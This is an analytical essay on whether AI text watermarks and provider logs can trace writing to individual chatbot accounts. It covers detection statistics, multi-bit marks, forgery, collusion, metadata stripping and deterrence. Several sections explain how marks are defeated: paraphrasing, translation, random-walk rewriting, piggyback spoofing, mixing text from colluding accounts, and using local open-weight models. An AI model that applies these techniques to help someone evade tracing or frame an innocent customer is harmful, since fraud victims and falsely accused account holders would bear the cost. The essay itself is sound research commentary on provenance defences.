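Some American courts guard against this by requiring evidence before they order a company to name an anonymous writer. Under the test a New Jersey appeals court set out in Dendrite v. Doe (2001), the plaintiff must try to notify the writer, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the writer's anonymity against the plaintiff's need for the name.

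The pensioners could probably pass this test, since they have the letter and proof of their payments. The hospital should fail if it sued for defamation over a truthful memo, although it might do better by alleging a breach of patient confidentiality. Such a procedure can help victims only if the provider keeps some record of the account, but it does not require every customer to show a passport or every text to carry an account number.

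## How reliably a text can name one account among millions

A mark could help catch the pension fraudster or expose the nurse only if it led to the right account. The provider would have to pick out one customer from perhaps 180 million using 400 tokens of text.

Checking a text against a separate key for every account identifies the account more reliably when the text is short, but reading back an account number embedded in the text is much faster. The best recent designs combine elements of both methods.

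### Trying every key

In an early and much-studied kind of watermark, the software uses the account's key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into two halves before it generates each token. It then raises the probability of the tokens in one half, so marked text contains more of these favoured tokens than chance would produce. To test a text against a key, the provider repeats the splits and counts the favoured tokens.

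If the pension letter doesn't carry that key's mark, each of its 400 tokens has an even chance of landing in the favoured half. The count then averages 200, with a standard deviation of 10, and roughly follows a bell curve. A provider with only one key could therefore set its threshold at 224 and would wrongly flag about one unmarked letter in 100.

With a million keys, the same threshold would match about 10,000 accounts to every letter. Even a far stricter test goes wrong surprisingly often. If each of *N* keys has a false-positive rate of *p*, the chance that at least one of them matches an unmarked text is

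1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

For a million keys, each with a false-positive rate of one in a million, this comes to 63%. To hold the chance of any false match to 1%, the provider has to set *p* at about 0.01 divided by the number of keys:

| Accounts | False-positive rate per key | Favoured tokens needed out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 224 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 257 |
| 180 million | 1 in 18 billion | 265 |
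| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 268 |

The threshold rises by 33 tokens when the task changes from detecting the model to naming an account, but by only 11 when the number of accounts grows from a million to a billion.

The chance that the fraudster's key clears these thresholds depends on how strongly the provider marks its text. The next table gives that chance for marks that put an average of 60%, 65% or 70% of tokens in the favoured half.

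| Favoured tokens, on average | One key (224) | A million keys (257) | A billion keys (268) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 65% | over 99.9% | 62% | 20% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

With the weakest of these marks, a single shared key would show that the model wrote the text in 19 letters out of 20, but a separate key for each account would identify the account in only one letter out of 25. A mark can therefore be good for detection but nearly useless for attribution. Shorter texts need a higher share of favoured tokens. To pick one account out of a million, the provider needs 64% in a 400-token letter and 70% in a 200-token one.

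The formula assumes that different keys' results on an unmarked text are independent, which should be nearly true if the provider generates its keys at random. If the results were related, the 63% would change, but the 1% limit would still hold, because the chance that any key matches can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

Assuming that the tokens are independent is riskier. If the letter repeats the phrase "your forgotten pension" five times, a key splits the vocabulary in much the same way each time, so the repeats add little new evidence. An innocent account that happens to score well on the phrase will score well all five times. The provider can guard against this by counting each repeated phrase once, but then it has less text to test.

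The provider can also reduce the number of suspects. Jiang and colleagues suggest excluding customers the provider already trusts, or using network addresses and behaviour to pick out likely culprits. With 1,000 candidates left, the threshold falls from 265 to 243. But the 1% limit then covers only those candidates, and if the fraudster isn't among them, the provider will either find no match or accuse someone innocent.

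### Writing a number into the text

Identifying one account among a million takes a 20-bit number, and one among a billion takes 30 bits. In the simplest design, the key assigns each token to one of the bits and splits the vocabulary into a half that stands for 0 and a half that stands for 1. The software favours the half that matches that bit of the account number. The pension letter has about 13 tokens for each of 30 bits, and the detector decides each bit by a majority vote among its tokens.

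This needs no search, but the provider has to read every bit correctly. If each bit has an independent 1% chance of being misread, the provider will read a 20-bit identifier correctly 82% of the time and a 30-bit identifier 74% of the time.

An error rate of 1% per bit is also optimistic. If 65% of tokens fall in the intended half, a majority vote of 13 tokens gives the right bit about 87% of the time, and all 30 bits are correct in fewer than 2% of letters. With the same 65% rate, giving each of a billion accounts its own key and picking the key that scores highest would find the right account nearly half the time. This method is more accurate because each key's score uses all 400 tokens, while majority voting decides each bit from only 13 and ignores how close the vote was.

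A misread number can also look valid. Twenty-eight bits allow 268 million numbers, and if ChatGPT had assigned 180 million of them, two out of three misread numbers would belong to a real customer.

Error-correcting codes reduce both problems by adding redundancy to the number. The idea is similar to recording four points on a straight line when two are enough to define it. If the detector misreads one point, the other three still line up, which reveals the mistake. These codes make valid encoded numbers differ from each other in many places, so the detector can usually repair or reject a number that contains a few errors.

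Cohen and colleagues show that any yes-or-no watermark can be adapted to carry a number. The provider creates two keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and marks successive blocks of text with the keys that match the bits of the account number. A 30-bit number can distinguish about a billion accounts, but the detector has to try only 60 keys instead of one per account. The amount of text required grows with the number of bits, and so only with the logarithm of the number of users. But a short text may not have enough blocks to cover every bit.

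### Results from 200 tokens

Published designs have improved quickly. One earlier method, which tried every possible message, took about eight hours to extract 32 bits from a single text. In *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) aimed to keep the accuracy of trying every message while matching the speed of methods that read the bits directly.

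Their design works as follows:

1. The software cuts the account number into segments of several bits.
2. It adds extra segments using a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code common in storage devices.
3. For each token, the key picks one segment, and that segment's value determines which words the software favours.
4. The detector tries every possible value of each segment separately, then uses the extra segments to repair mistakes.

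If a 20-bit number were split into five four-bit segments, the detector would need to try only 16 values for each segment, or 80 in all, instead of about a million. Qu and colleagues also balance the assignment of tokens to segments, because some words are much more common than others and random assignment can leave a segment with hardly any tokens. They recovered the complete 20-bit number from 97.6% of 200-token texts, compared with 49.2% for an earlier method that assigned bits to tokens. Extracting 32 bits took 0.6 seconds.

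Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, went back to checking every account but made each check very fast. The provider keeps a secret codebook that turns each 24-bit account number into a codeword of up to 200 bits, with one bit per token. The detector reads a noisy version of the codeword from the text and finds the nearest entry in the codebook. In their tests, any two 200-bit codewords differed in at least 62 places, so the detector could misread up to 30 bits and still find the right account. Searching all 16.8 million entries took less than a tenth of a second.

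The codebook doubles in size with every extra bit, and Janas and colleagues found 32 bits impractical. They suggest instead writing half of the account number into each half of a longer text. The pension letter has room for two 16-bit halves, enough for 4.3 billion accounts.

*PURA* describes a method that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At each step, a random point between 0 and 1 determines which token comes next, and the method shifts that point by an amount that encodes up to three bits. To recover the bits from a text, the software calculates how strongly each token supports 0 or 1 and adds up this evidence across the text, rather than assigning each token a 0 or 1. If a built-in consistency check fails for a group of bits, the software flips the bit with the weakest evidence.

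The table compares these methods on 200-token texts. A text counts as a success only if the detector recovers the entire number.

| Method | Bits | Accounts it could number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 24 | 16.8 million | 65.6% |
| Qu and colleagues | 20 | 1 million | 97.6% |
| Qu and colleagues | 32 | 4.3 billion | 94.0% |
| Janas and colleagues | 24 | 16.8 million | 99.8% |
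| *PURA*, checking with a smaller related model | 36 | 69 billion | 91.7% |
| *PURA*, checking with the model that wrote the text | 36 | 69 billion | 97.2% |

Some papers emphasise the share of individual bits recovered, which can be misleading. In *PURA*'s tests, a rival method called StealthInk got 80% of the bits right in 36-bit numbers but recovered the complete number from only 0.5% of texts. PURA got 99.02% of the bits right when checking with the smaller model. If its errors had been independent, it would have recovered about 70% of the complete numbers, but it recovered 91.7% because the errors clustered in a minority of difficult texts. This clustering helps a provider, which could decline to name anyone when a text gives weak evidence.

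### Sentences and images

*SAEMark* uses a separate key for each account, but it marks whole sentences instead of tokens. The key sets a target score for each sentence, and the software generates up to 50 versions of the sentence and keeps the one whose score is closest to the target. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, identifies features in the sentence, and the score measures how far the sentence's meaning is concentrated in a few of them. The detector compares the sentences' scores with every account's targets.

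This approach gives the detector less evidence, since a letter of sixteen sentences provides sixteen measurements instead of 400. In tests at a fixed text length, SAEMark identified the right user more than 90% of the time among 1,024 users and 75% of the time among 8,192. That could be accurate enough for the drug company with 2,000 employees but not for a public chatbot. Longer texts should make it possible to distinguish more users.

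Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing attribution at the scale of a large service, though mainly with images. They give each user a 64-bit string, chosen to differ as much as possible from the others. Among 100,000 random strings, the two most similar agreed in 56 bits, compared with 47 for strings chosen by their method. They attribute an image to a user only if at least 90% of the bits agree.

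In experiments with 100,000 users, the method correctly attributed at least 98% of unaltered images for more than 99.9% of the users. For 100 million users, it would correctly attribute a calculated 99.99% or more of marked images, but the chance that an unmarked image matches somebody would be up to 6%. The 6% limit comes from the formula for many keys, with a chance of about six in ten billion for each user. With a billion users, the limit would rise to 46%.

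They also tested the method on text, with up to 100,000 users, and concluded that it works there too. However, that experiment added marks to existing Wikipedia passages, so it provides little evidence of how well a chatbot could mark its own writing.

### From the laboratory to a chatbot

Success rates above 90% look hard to reconcile with the much lower detection rates for SynthID-Text, even though its detector only has to determine whether a text is marked. Nemecek and colleagues detected 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400.

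This is partly because some of the account marks are much stronger. Janas and colleagues multiply the odds of each favoured word by about 400. Like Qu and colleagues, they also always output the highest-scoring word, whereas a chatbot normally draws at random. SynthID-Text, in the version that Nemecek and colleagues tested, leaves each word's probability unchanged on average. Another language model rated the heavily marked texts in *Look It Up* about as good as unmarked ones, but their perplexity rose.

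The model's training also matters. Developers turn a base model, which continues a text, into a chatbot by training it to follow instructions, and this tends to make its word choices more predictable. With the recommended version of their method, Janas and colleagues recovered 24-bit numbers from every 200-token text by a base version of Llama 3.2, but from only 90.6% of those by the instruction-trained version. For 127-token texts by the instruction-trained version, the rate was 61.6%.

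The task similarly affects how often SynthID-Text's watermark is detected. *SAEMark* reports that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the watermark was detected in 97% of texts that continued web pages but only 63% of responses to instructions. The lower figure is much closer to what Nemecek and colleagues found.

PURA does well without changing the model's probabilities, so a strong tilt isn't essential. But its detector runs a language model over the text to work out how much choice there was at each token. Nemecek and colleagues scored SynthID-Text with a plain average, so a more sophisticated detector might narrow the gap.

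A rough calculation suggests that SynthID-Text, at its measured detection rate, could rarely identify one account among a million from a 400-token text. For the pension letter, that rate corresponds to an average of about 226 favoured tokens. Slightly more than half of such letters clear the threshold of 224 for a single key, but only about one in 1,000 reaches the 257 needed to pick one account out of a million. With a watermark of that strength, a text would need about 1,900 tokens for the provider to identify the account half the time. The calculation assumes that every letter is equally easy to mark, so in practice a few unusually free-flowing letters would contain more favoured tokens than it predicts.

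Identifying an account from code is even harder, because Nemecek and colleagues' detector barely beat guessing on code even when the question was yes-or-no. *SAEMark* also reports only yes-or-no tests on code, in which its new method caught 50% of marked programs at a false-positive rate of 1% and SynthID-Text caught 26%. Someone who uses a chatbot to write malware would be much harder to trace from the program alone than someone who uses it to write long emails.

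A fraud gang that writes a great deal is easier to identify than a person who writes one letter, because investigators can combine evidence from texts they already know came from the same user. Jiang and colleagues raised their average success rate on images from 99.8% to almost exactly 100% by taking a majority vote over several images from each user. In a romance scam, an investigator could pool weeks of messages from one profile, though a gang that spread its work over many accounts would leave less evidence for identifying each one.

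### What counts as the right answer

Calculating these error rates requires agreement on which attributions are correct. Agreement is easy when a chatbot wrote the whole letter or none of it, but harder when it copied, shortened or corrected someone else's. The ledger in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* makes it possible to define the correct attribution exactly.

A selection rule decides which passages in each response count as the provider's, and *R*(*x*, *u*) is the set of passages it selects from response *u* to prompt *x*. A text is attributable if it belongs to the union of these sets over the whole ledger. A wider definition also includes texts that differ from a selected passage by no more than a stated amount. A detector makes a false positive when it accepts a text that is not attributable, and a false negative when it rejects one that is.

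The rule must also be sound, which means that nobody can choose a text in advance and then get it into the set through prompting, such as by telling the model to copy it. A sound rule therefore has to leave out passages that the model was very likely to produce given the prompt. Soundness alone isn't enough, because a rule that never selects anything is also sound.

The definition covers only the provider, but one can extend it by imagining a separate ledger for each account. It then determines which account the wording belongs to when the suspicious pensioner pastes the fraudster's letter into ChatGPT. If ChatGPT merely repeats the letter, a sound rule assigns the wording to the fraudster's account alone, even though both accounts' logs contain it. If ChatGPT rewrites the letter in simpler language, the new wording belongs to the pensioner's account. A watermark tends to give the same result,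 because a model that is copying has no real choice of words and so leaves little trace of the key.

*Ideal Attribution* also argues that researchers' usual definition of false positives is too narrow, because it considers only text produced independently of the watermark key and almost everyone has some contact with AI writing. A journalist who quotes a chatbot or picks up its phrases is no longer independent of the key. The paper proposes a stronger standard, under which even someone who can use both the model and the detector should have almost no chance of finding a text on which the detector and the ledger disagree. It shows that an existing cryptographic method meets this standard for an artificial model that chooses every bit by coin toss, and then examines how far the guarantee extends to real models.

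### What a match proves

Forgery aside, a match at a strict threshold is strong evidence that the provider's software chose much of the text's wording for one account. It doesn't show who was using the account, who posted the text or whose ideas it contains. With the nurse's memo or the pensioner's simplified letter, the detector could identify the right account and an investigator could still draw the wrong conclusion about its owner.

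Error rates are also less certain for text written partly by a person and partly by a model. Nemecek and colleagues point out that providers set a detector's threshold using unmarked text, and that researchers have published few results for human writing that a model has edited. Google's released detector can return "uncertain" as well as yes or no. The case for including that option would be even stronger for a detector that names customers.

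The acceptable error rate for an accusation depends on how many texts the provider checks. Suppose the police submit 100 letters they suspect came from a particular chatbot, and half of them did. If the provider identifies 90% of those, it names 45 accounts correctly. If each of the 50 unmarked letters has a 1% chance of matching an account, the provider also names an innocent customer about once in every two batches. Only about 1% of the accounts it names are therefore innocent, which seems low enough to justify a closer look at each one.

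Suppose a forum sends the provider a million posts, of which only 1,000 carry the provider's mark. At the same error rates, the provider would correctly name 900 accounts and wrongly name almost 10,000. About 92% of the matches would name innocent people, even though the test correctly clears 99% of unmarked posts, so the provider could not justify banning or reporting customers on the basis of a match alone.

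To keep the chance of any false accusation in the whole sweep to 1%, the provider would have to lower the chance of a false match to one in 100 million per post. With 180 million accounts and posts as long as the pension letter, the threshold would rise from 265 favoured tokens to 283. A mark that puts 70% of tokens in the favoured half would then identify the right account 37% of the time, down from 95%.

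A provider can accept more errors if it treats the match as a lead. *PURA* suggests that when a text is too short or too heavily rewritten to yield the whole number, the readable bits can still narrow down the candidates. If a provider could confidently read 20 bits of a 28-bit number, about 170 of ChatGPT's 180 million accounts would fit. The provider could then search those accounts' logs for the letter. Finding it there, along with a prompt asking how to deceive pensioners, would be much better evidence than the mark.

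If the provider has deleted its logs, there may be nothing else to check the mark against, and the case rests heavily on an error rate that nobody has measured directly. Nemecek et al. and Janas et al. tested their detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. The far lower rates needed to accuse someone are calculated with formulas like the ones above, which assume that the text fits their statistical model. To confirm a rate of one in 100 million directly, a provider would have to check about 300 million unmarked texts against every account without a false match.

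## What survives editing, forgery and a change of model

Most of these success rates are for unedited text. The pension fraudster might post the letter unchanged, but might also shorten, reword or translate it. Somebody could also add a fraudulent line to a text that an honest customer had generated, and the mark would still lead to that customer.

### How the three records compare

| What happens to the text | Mark showing the model | Account number in the wording | Metadata | Output log, if the provider kept one |
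|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Intact | Intact | Lost | Exact match |
| Light editing | Usually detectable | Often readable in a long text | Lost unless the editing software supports it | Close match |
| Full rewriting | Much weaker | Often lost | Lost | Usually found in small tests |
| Translation | Lost | Lost | Lost | Search for shared words fails |
| Excerpting | Weaker as the excerpt shrinks | Lost sooner | Lost | Exact match unless very short |

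Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that the watermark survives small edits and mixing with human writing, as long as enough marked tokens remain. Paraphrasing by a second model weakens it substantially, and translation destroys it. If a colleague translated the nurse's memo back into Polish, for example, the watermark would disappear. Anthropic lists the same weaknesses for Claude's watermark, as well as very short passages.

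A mark is also more likely to remain detectable after a rewrite if the text is long. Suppose a rewrite leaves 55% of tokens in the favoured half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts would miss a 200-token note about four times in five, but a 2,000-token report only about once in 60.

The log is the most durable of the three records. In tests by Krishna and colleagues, searching a small log for shared words identified heavily rewritten text far more reliably than an early watermark did. That search would fail on a translation, which shares few words with the original, but a search by meaning might work if the software handled both languages. Some details also don't change in translation. The letter has to tell pensioners where to send the fee, so the provider could search for the phone number or web address, unless the fraudster added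 it after leaving the chat.

### Why the account number goes first

A provider can recognise its model's writing from just an overall excess of favoured tokens, so every token that survives helps. Naming an account requires either a much larger excess or a correct reading of every part of a number. The table below shows the difference for a mark that puts 70% of tokens in the favoured half on average. The first two columns of results allow a 1% chance of a false match.

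| Text | Shared key shows the model | Separate keys name one of 180 million accounts | Majority vote recovers a 30-bit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole letter, unchanged | over 99.9% | 95% | 14% |
| Whole letter, with the mark gone from half the tokens | 95% | under 1% | under 0.1% |
| Unchanged excerpt of 100 tokens | 97% | under 1% | under 0.1% |

After the rewrite, the provider can still recognise its model in 19 letters out of 20, but can almost never name the customer. Quoting a single paragraph has much the same effect. Error-correcting codes would improve the last column, but they add extra bits, which need more text to carry them.

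Cohen and colleagues show the same gap in a scheme with mathematical guarantees. They divide the model's output into blocks, each with enough freedom in its wording to hold a mark. If one block survives in recognisable form, the provider can detect the watermark. To recover a number, the provider needs at least one surviving block for every bit, and each block carries a bit chosen at random. For a 30-bit number, that takes about 120 surviving blocks on average. With a code that tolerates three missing bits, the average drops to about 65. Cohen and colleagues found that tolerating some missing bits reduces the text needed for tracing.

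Developers of newer marks are trying to close the gap. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* that existing methods can become less robust as the message grows, and they offer a design meant to avoid this. *HiMark* (2026) reports an extraction accuracy of 90.01% after paraphrasing, for 32-bit messages in 300-token texts. That would be a large advance if 90.01% is the share of messages recovered in full. If it is the share of individual bits recovered, and the errors are independent, the full message would survive in only about 3% of texts.

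### A theorem about determined attackers

Better engineering can't make a mark permanent, at least under the conditions that Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, set out. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark withstands only a specified set of changes, such as copying or small edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

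1. The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good a response to the original prompt.
2. The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good response to any other.

In the proof, each good pension letter is a point on a map. A detector with a low false-positive rate must treat most of these letters as unmarked. The attacker starts at the marked letter and moves at random from one good letter to the next, rejecting any step that lowers the quality. After enough steps, the letter reached is almost independent of the starting point and the secret key, so the detector is no more likely to flag it than a letter written by hand. If the false-positive rate is *p*, the attacker succeeds with a probability of about (1 − *p*)/2 in the simpler version of the theorem. A fuller version raises this to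 nearly 1 − *p*, the most that any attacker could achieve.

The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, and the attacker doesn't need the key or a model as capable as the watermarked one. It also applies to watermarks that encode account numbers, because a detector that can identify an account can also show that a watermark is present.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three published text watermarks, using 200-token continuations of news articles. Average detection scores fell from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations above chance to 0.7–1.6. GPT-4's ratings favored the originals only slightly, with averages between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

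The second assumption fails for prompts with only one correct answer, because there are no other good responses to reach. But a watermark can't be embedded in those answers either.

The theorem doesn't show that removing a mark is easy. The number of steps depends on how quickly the changes lead away from the original, which varies by kind of text. Nemecek and colleagues interpret the result as ruling out a mark that can't be removed, but not as showing that marks are useless. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect weak marks to make misinformation and cheating more expensive or inconvenient, but not to stop a determined attacker.

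The result also favours the fraudster over the nurse. Wandering from one version to another preserves the quality of the text but not necessarily its meaning. The fraudster can use any letter that persuades pensioners to pay, while the nurse's memo has to keep its dates, names and figures, which leaves far fewer acceptable versions.

### What platforms do to Content Credentials

Metadata can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. A recipient needs both the content and its manifest to check where a file came from, and according to *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), separating the two is trivial. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a manifest is evidence of a file's origin, but a missing manifest proves nothing.

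Social media platforms often remove provenance metadata from uploaded files. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials and posted it to eight large platforms in October 2025. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

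The news site Indicator, which investigates digital deception, counted visible labels instead. In its first audit, also from October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos on the same platforms for a second audit in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

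Results also depended on which company's tool made the file. In the second audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta did not seem to be adding credentials to images and videos from its own AI website.

These audits can't show how many files kept their credentials, because a platform can read the credentials, display a label and then delete them. Few images seem to carry credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that checks between May and July 2026 found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images. The rate may be low partly because few cameras and programs add credentials, and partly because many websites remove them.

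*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests putting a pointer to the credentials in a watermark, so that software can find them again after a platform removes them. This could work well for images. In text, the pointer would be another number for the detector to read bit by bit, so it would be about as fragile as an account number.

Platforms could also treat missing credentials as suspicious, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) observes that this would work only if websites reliably preserved credentials.

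### When the mark leads to an innocent customer

If a mark disappears, a guilty person may escape. Forgery is worse, because it can lead investigators to someone who did nothing wrong.

Suppose a clerk at a pension fund drafts a letter with a chatbot that marks its text with the user's account number. A fraudster gets a copy, changes the phone number, adds a sentence about a fee and mails it out. Nearly all the text still comes from the clerk's session, so the provider can read the clerk's account number in it. Even a tiny false-positive rate doesn't protect the clerk, because it only measures how often text matches an account by chance.

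Researchers call this piggyback spoofing. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) credits Pang and colleagues with introducing it in 2024. They showed that a forger can change the meaning of a marked text by altering a few words, or insert hate speech, while the mark remains detectable. Making the mark more robust to a customer's corrections worsens this problem, because the mark will also survive a forger's additions.

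Forgers may also be able to write new text that carries somebody else's mark. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues worked out which words an early watermark favoured and used that knowledge to forge it. When all customers share a key, such a forgery mainly damages the company's reputation. If every account had its own key, the forger would need to learn one customer's pattern, which would probably take a lot of that customer's text. A columnist who publishes AI-assisted articles every week would be more exposed than somebody who uses a chatbot for private emails.

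Several defences can reveal that someone has altered a text. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) combines a robust watermark with a fragile one in every token. In the clerk's letter, the robust mark would still identify the source, while damage to the fragile one would show that someone had since changed the text. *DualGuard* (2025) also uses two marks, and tries to find where inserted text begins within the model's own writing. An and colleagues trained a mark to break when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does.

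An honest correction would also damage a fragile mark, so the damage can't show who changed the text or why. The damage should still stop a provider from treating the whole letter as the clerk's. Experimental marks that the public can check but not forge would prevent people from putting a false mark on new text. But if such a mark tolerated edits, somebody could still alter a genuine text and keep its mark.

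The output log would protect the clerk better because it would contain the original letter, with the right phone number and no fee. Comparing the two letters would expose the forgery in minutes. If a provider added account marks but deleted its logs, neither it nor its customers could easily disprove a false accusation.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attacks in which someone removes a file's metadata manifest and attaches a new one with different claims. The new signature can be valid even if the claims are false. If the metadata and the watermark disagree about where a file came from, an investigator should trust neither without further evidence.

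### Several accounts, one letter

A gang with several accounts can request the same letter through each one and combine the results, which researchers call collusion. If half of the pension letter's tokens come from one account and half from another, and every account has its own key, each key matches only half of the text. With the 70% mark, the provider would pick out either account in only about one letter in 100. The gang would probably escape, but the provider would be unlikely to accuse anyone else.

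A plain account number fails more dangerously. The detector reads the right bit where the two accounts' numbers agree, but may read either bit where they differ. If the accounts have random 28-bit numbers and each differing bit is equally likely to be read either way, the result matches one of the gang's accounts only about once in 1,600 tries. As with other misread numbers, about two-thirds of the remaining results would point to an innocent customer. An error-correcting code would reject many of these mixtures, but ordinary codes are designed for accidental errors and don't guarantee that the provider will catch a colluder.

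Fingerprinting codes provide that guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate them with a film distributor who sends copies to several reviewers before the premiere. Each copy carries a different codeword, with one letter hidden in each scene. Reviewers who want to leak the film can mix scenes from their copies, but wherever their copies agree, they have only one version to use. The code makes these agreements distinctive enough to identify at least one leaker.

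Cohen and colleagues' multi-user watermark applies this to text. If up to *c* accounts collude, then with all but negligible probability the provider will name at least one of them and nobody outside the group. The scheme can't guarantee more than one name, because the group could use one member's text unchanged.

The guarantee holds if enough blocks of the model's output survive in recognisable form. For *n* accounts, the number required grows in proportion to

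*c*² × (log *c*)² × log *n* × *λ*,

where *λ* sets how small the chance of failure must be. Increasing the number of accounts from a million to 180 million adds less than 40% to the requirement, but going from two colluders to four multiplies it by 16. The known codes are also very long in practice, so a 400-token letter would be far too short. Months of messages from a romance scam might be enough. The scheme also depends on an underlying watermark that nobody without the key can distinguish from ordinary output, and its requirements are less favourable without one.

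Without such a code, people can combine their copies of a sound recording to hide who they are or to implicate someone else. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking*, tested five systems that hide a different user number in each copy of a recording. When they averaged just two users' copies, the number in the result matched neither user in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials, and the recording sounded almost the same. In a harder test with eight copies, they chose an innocent user in advance and steered one system to that user's number in 92.3% of attempts.

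Two chatbot replies have different words, so nobody can average them like copies of one recording. But the same weakness would affect any plain user number that several accounts can mix. Liu and colleagues also found a partial remedy, rejecting any result that the decoder read with unusually low or uneven confidence. This kept about 95% of genuine results and cut the success rate of deliberate false accusations to 4.4% or less. A provider that traces text could likewise refuse to name anyone when some bits are much less clear than others.

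### Writing without an account

All of these defences work only if the text came from the provider's model. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on their own computer needs no customer account and decides whether to mark or log anything. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that providers' records fail in this situation, and that even with hosted models, investigators may need help from companies in several countries.

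Switching to such a model used to mean accepting much worse writing. To check their 2023 attack, Zhang and colleagues had the small open model that made their random changes write 40 texts by itself. GPT-4 rated the watermarked originals much better every time. Open-weight models have since improved, and the best now trail the leading closed ones by only a few months. Somebody who wants a convincing letter about a forgotten pension can use one and get almost the same quality.

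The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company. These people still have an account, and the host may have their payment details but may not mark its output or keep chats. A smaller model that runs on a home computer is probably good enough for the pension letter.

That small gap could matter more to someone developing malware, who may need the most capable model available and so has a stronger reason to stay with a provider that checks identities. But a watermark would help little, because code carries so little of it. The provider would have to rely on its log and what it knows about the account.

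### Who would still be caught

Account marks would mainly catch people who generate a fairly long text from their own account and share it with few changes. Examples are an employee who leaks a chatbot's summary of an unpublished trial and a man who sends his ex-girlfriend's colleagues false clinical reports under an invented name.

People who write a great deal also risk being traced, even if they edit some of it. A romance scammer who sends hundreds of messages has to remember to disguise every one. Gangs make mistakes too, but their accounts may be stolen or rented, so a correct match may identify only the person whose name is on the account.

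A fraudster who rewrites every letter could usually avoid being identified by the mark, though a log search might still find the original text. One who uses a local model would avoid both the mark and the logs. Organised groups and state agencies can most easily use local models routinely, since they can buy the hardware and train their staff.

The nurse would be easier to trace than any of them. Someone who needed a chatbot to translate the memo into English may not be able to reword the translation without introducing mistakes, and having another chatbot reword it could add a second company's mark.

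## Whether people misuse less when they can be traced

A provider that traces the pension letter to its author solves one case. Tracing deters misuse only if it also stops other people from sending such letters, and nobody can count the letters that people decided not to write. One way to think about those decisions is deterrence theory, which assumes that people weigh what they could gain from an offence against the expected penalty, meaning the chance of being caught multiplied by the severity of the punishment.

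### One chance in 200

Four things have to happen before the letter costs the fraudster anything. The chances below are guesses, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

1. The mark survives in the forum post (0.5).
2. Somebody has the post checked (0.2).
3. The account leads to the right person (0.5).
4. The police, a court or another body takes action (0.1).

The chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one in 200. If the punishment would cost the fraudster the equivalent of $20,000, the expected penalty is $100, which is less than the fraudster would collect from four pensioners who each pay a $30 fee.

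| Link | Assumed chance | Overall risk if this link improves by 0.1 | Overall risk if this link is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mark survives | 0.5 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 100 |
| Somebody checks | 0.2 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 40 |
| The account leads to the right person | 0.5 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 100 |
| Action follows | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |

Watermarking research tries to make the mark survive, and identity checks try to link the account to a person. Even if both worked perfectly, the risk to a misuser would still be only one in 50. There is more to gain from getting people to check suspicious texts and act on the results, which a better watermark would not make them do.

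More checking has its own cost, because a provider that screens every post needs a stricter threshold and so misses more of the guilty.

A person's overall risk of being caught also grows with each letter they write. If each letter carries an independent one-in-200 risk, the chance of being caught at least once in 100 letters is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. In practice the risks are not independent, because someone who opens an account with a stolen passport hides their identity for every letter they write from it.

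### Being caught and being punished

In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews research on ordinary crime and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

Harsher sentences deterred little crime in most of the studies that Nagin finds convincing. Teenagers in Florida face much heavier punishment once they turn 18, but their offending barely falls at that age. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, police arrested people with two strikes about 20% less often than similar people with one, but this took the threat of at least 25 years in prison. In a randomised trial of ways to collect overdue fines, the threat of a short but almost certain spell in jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay.

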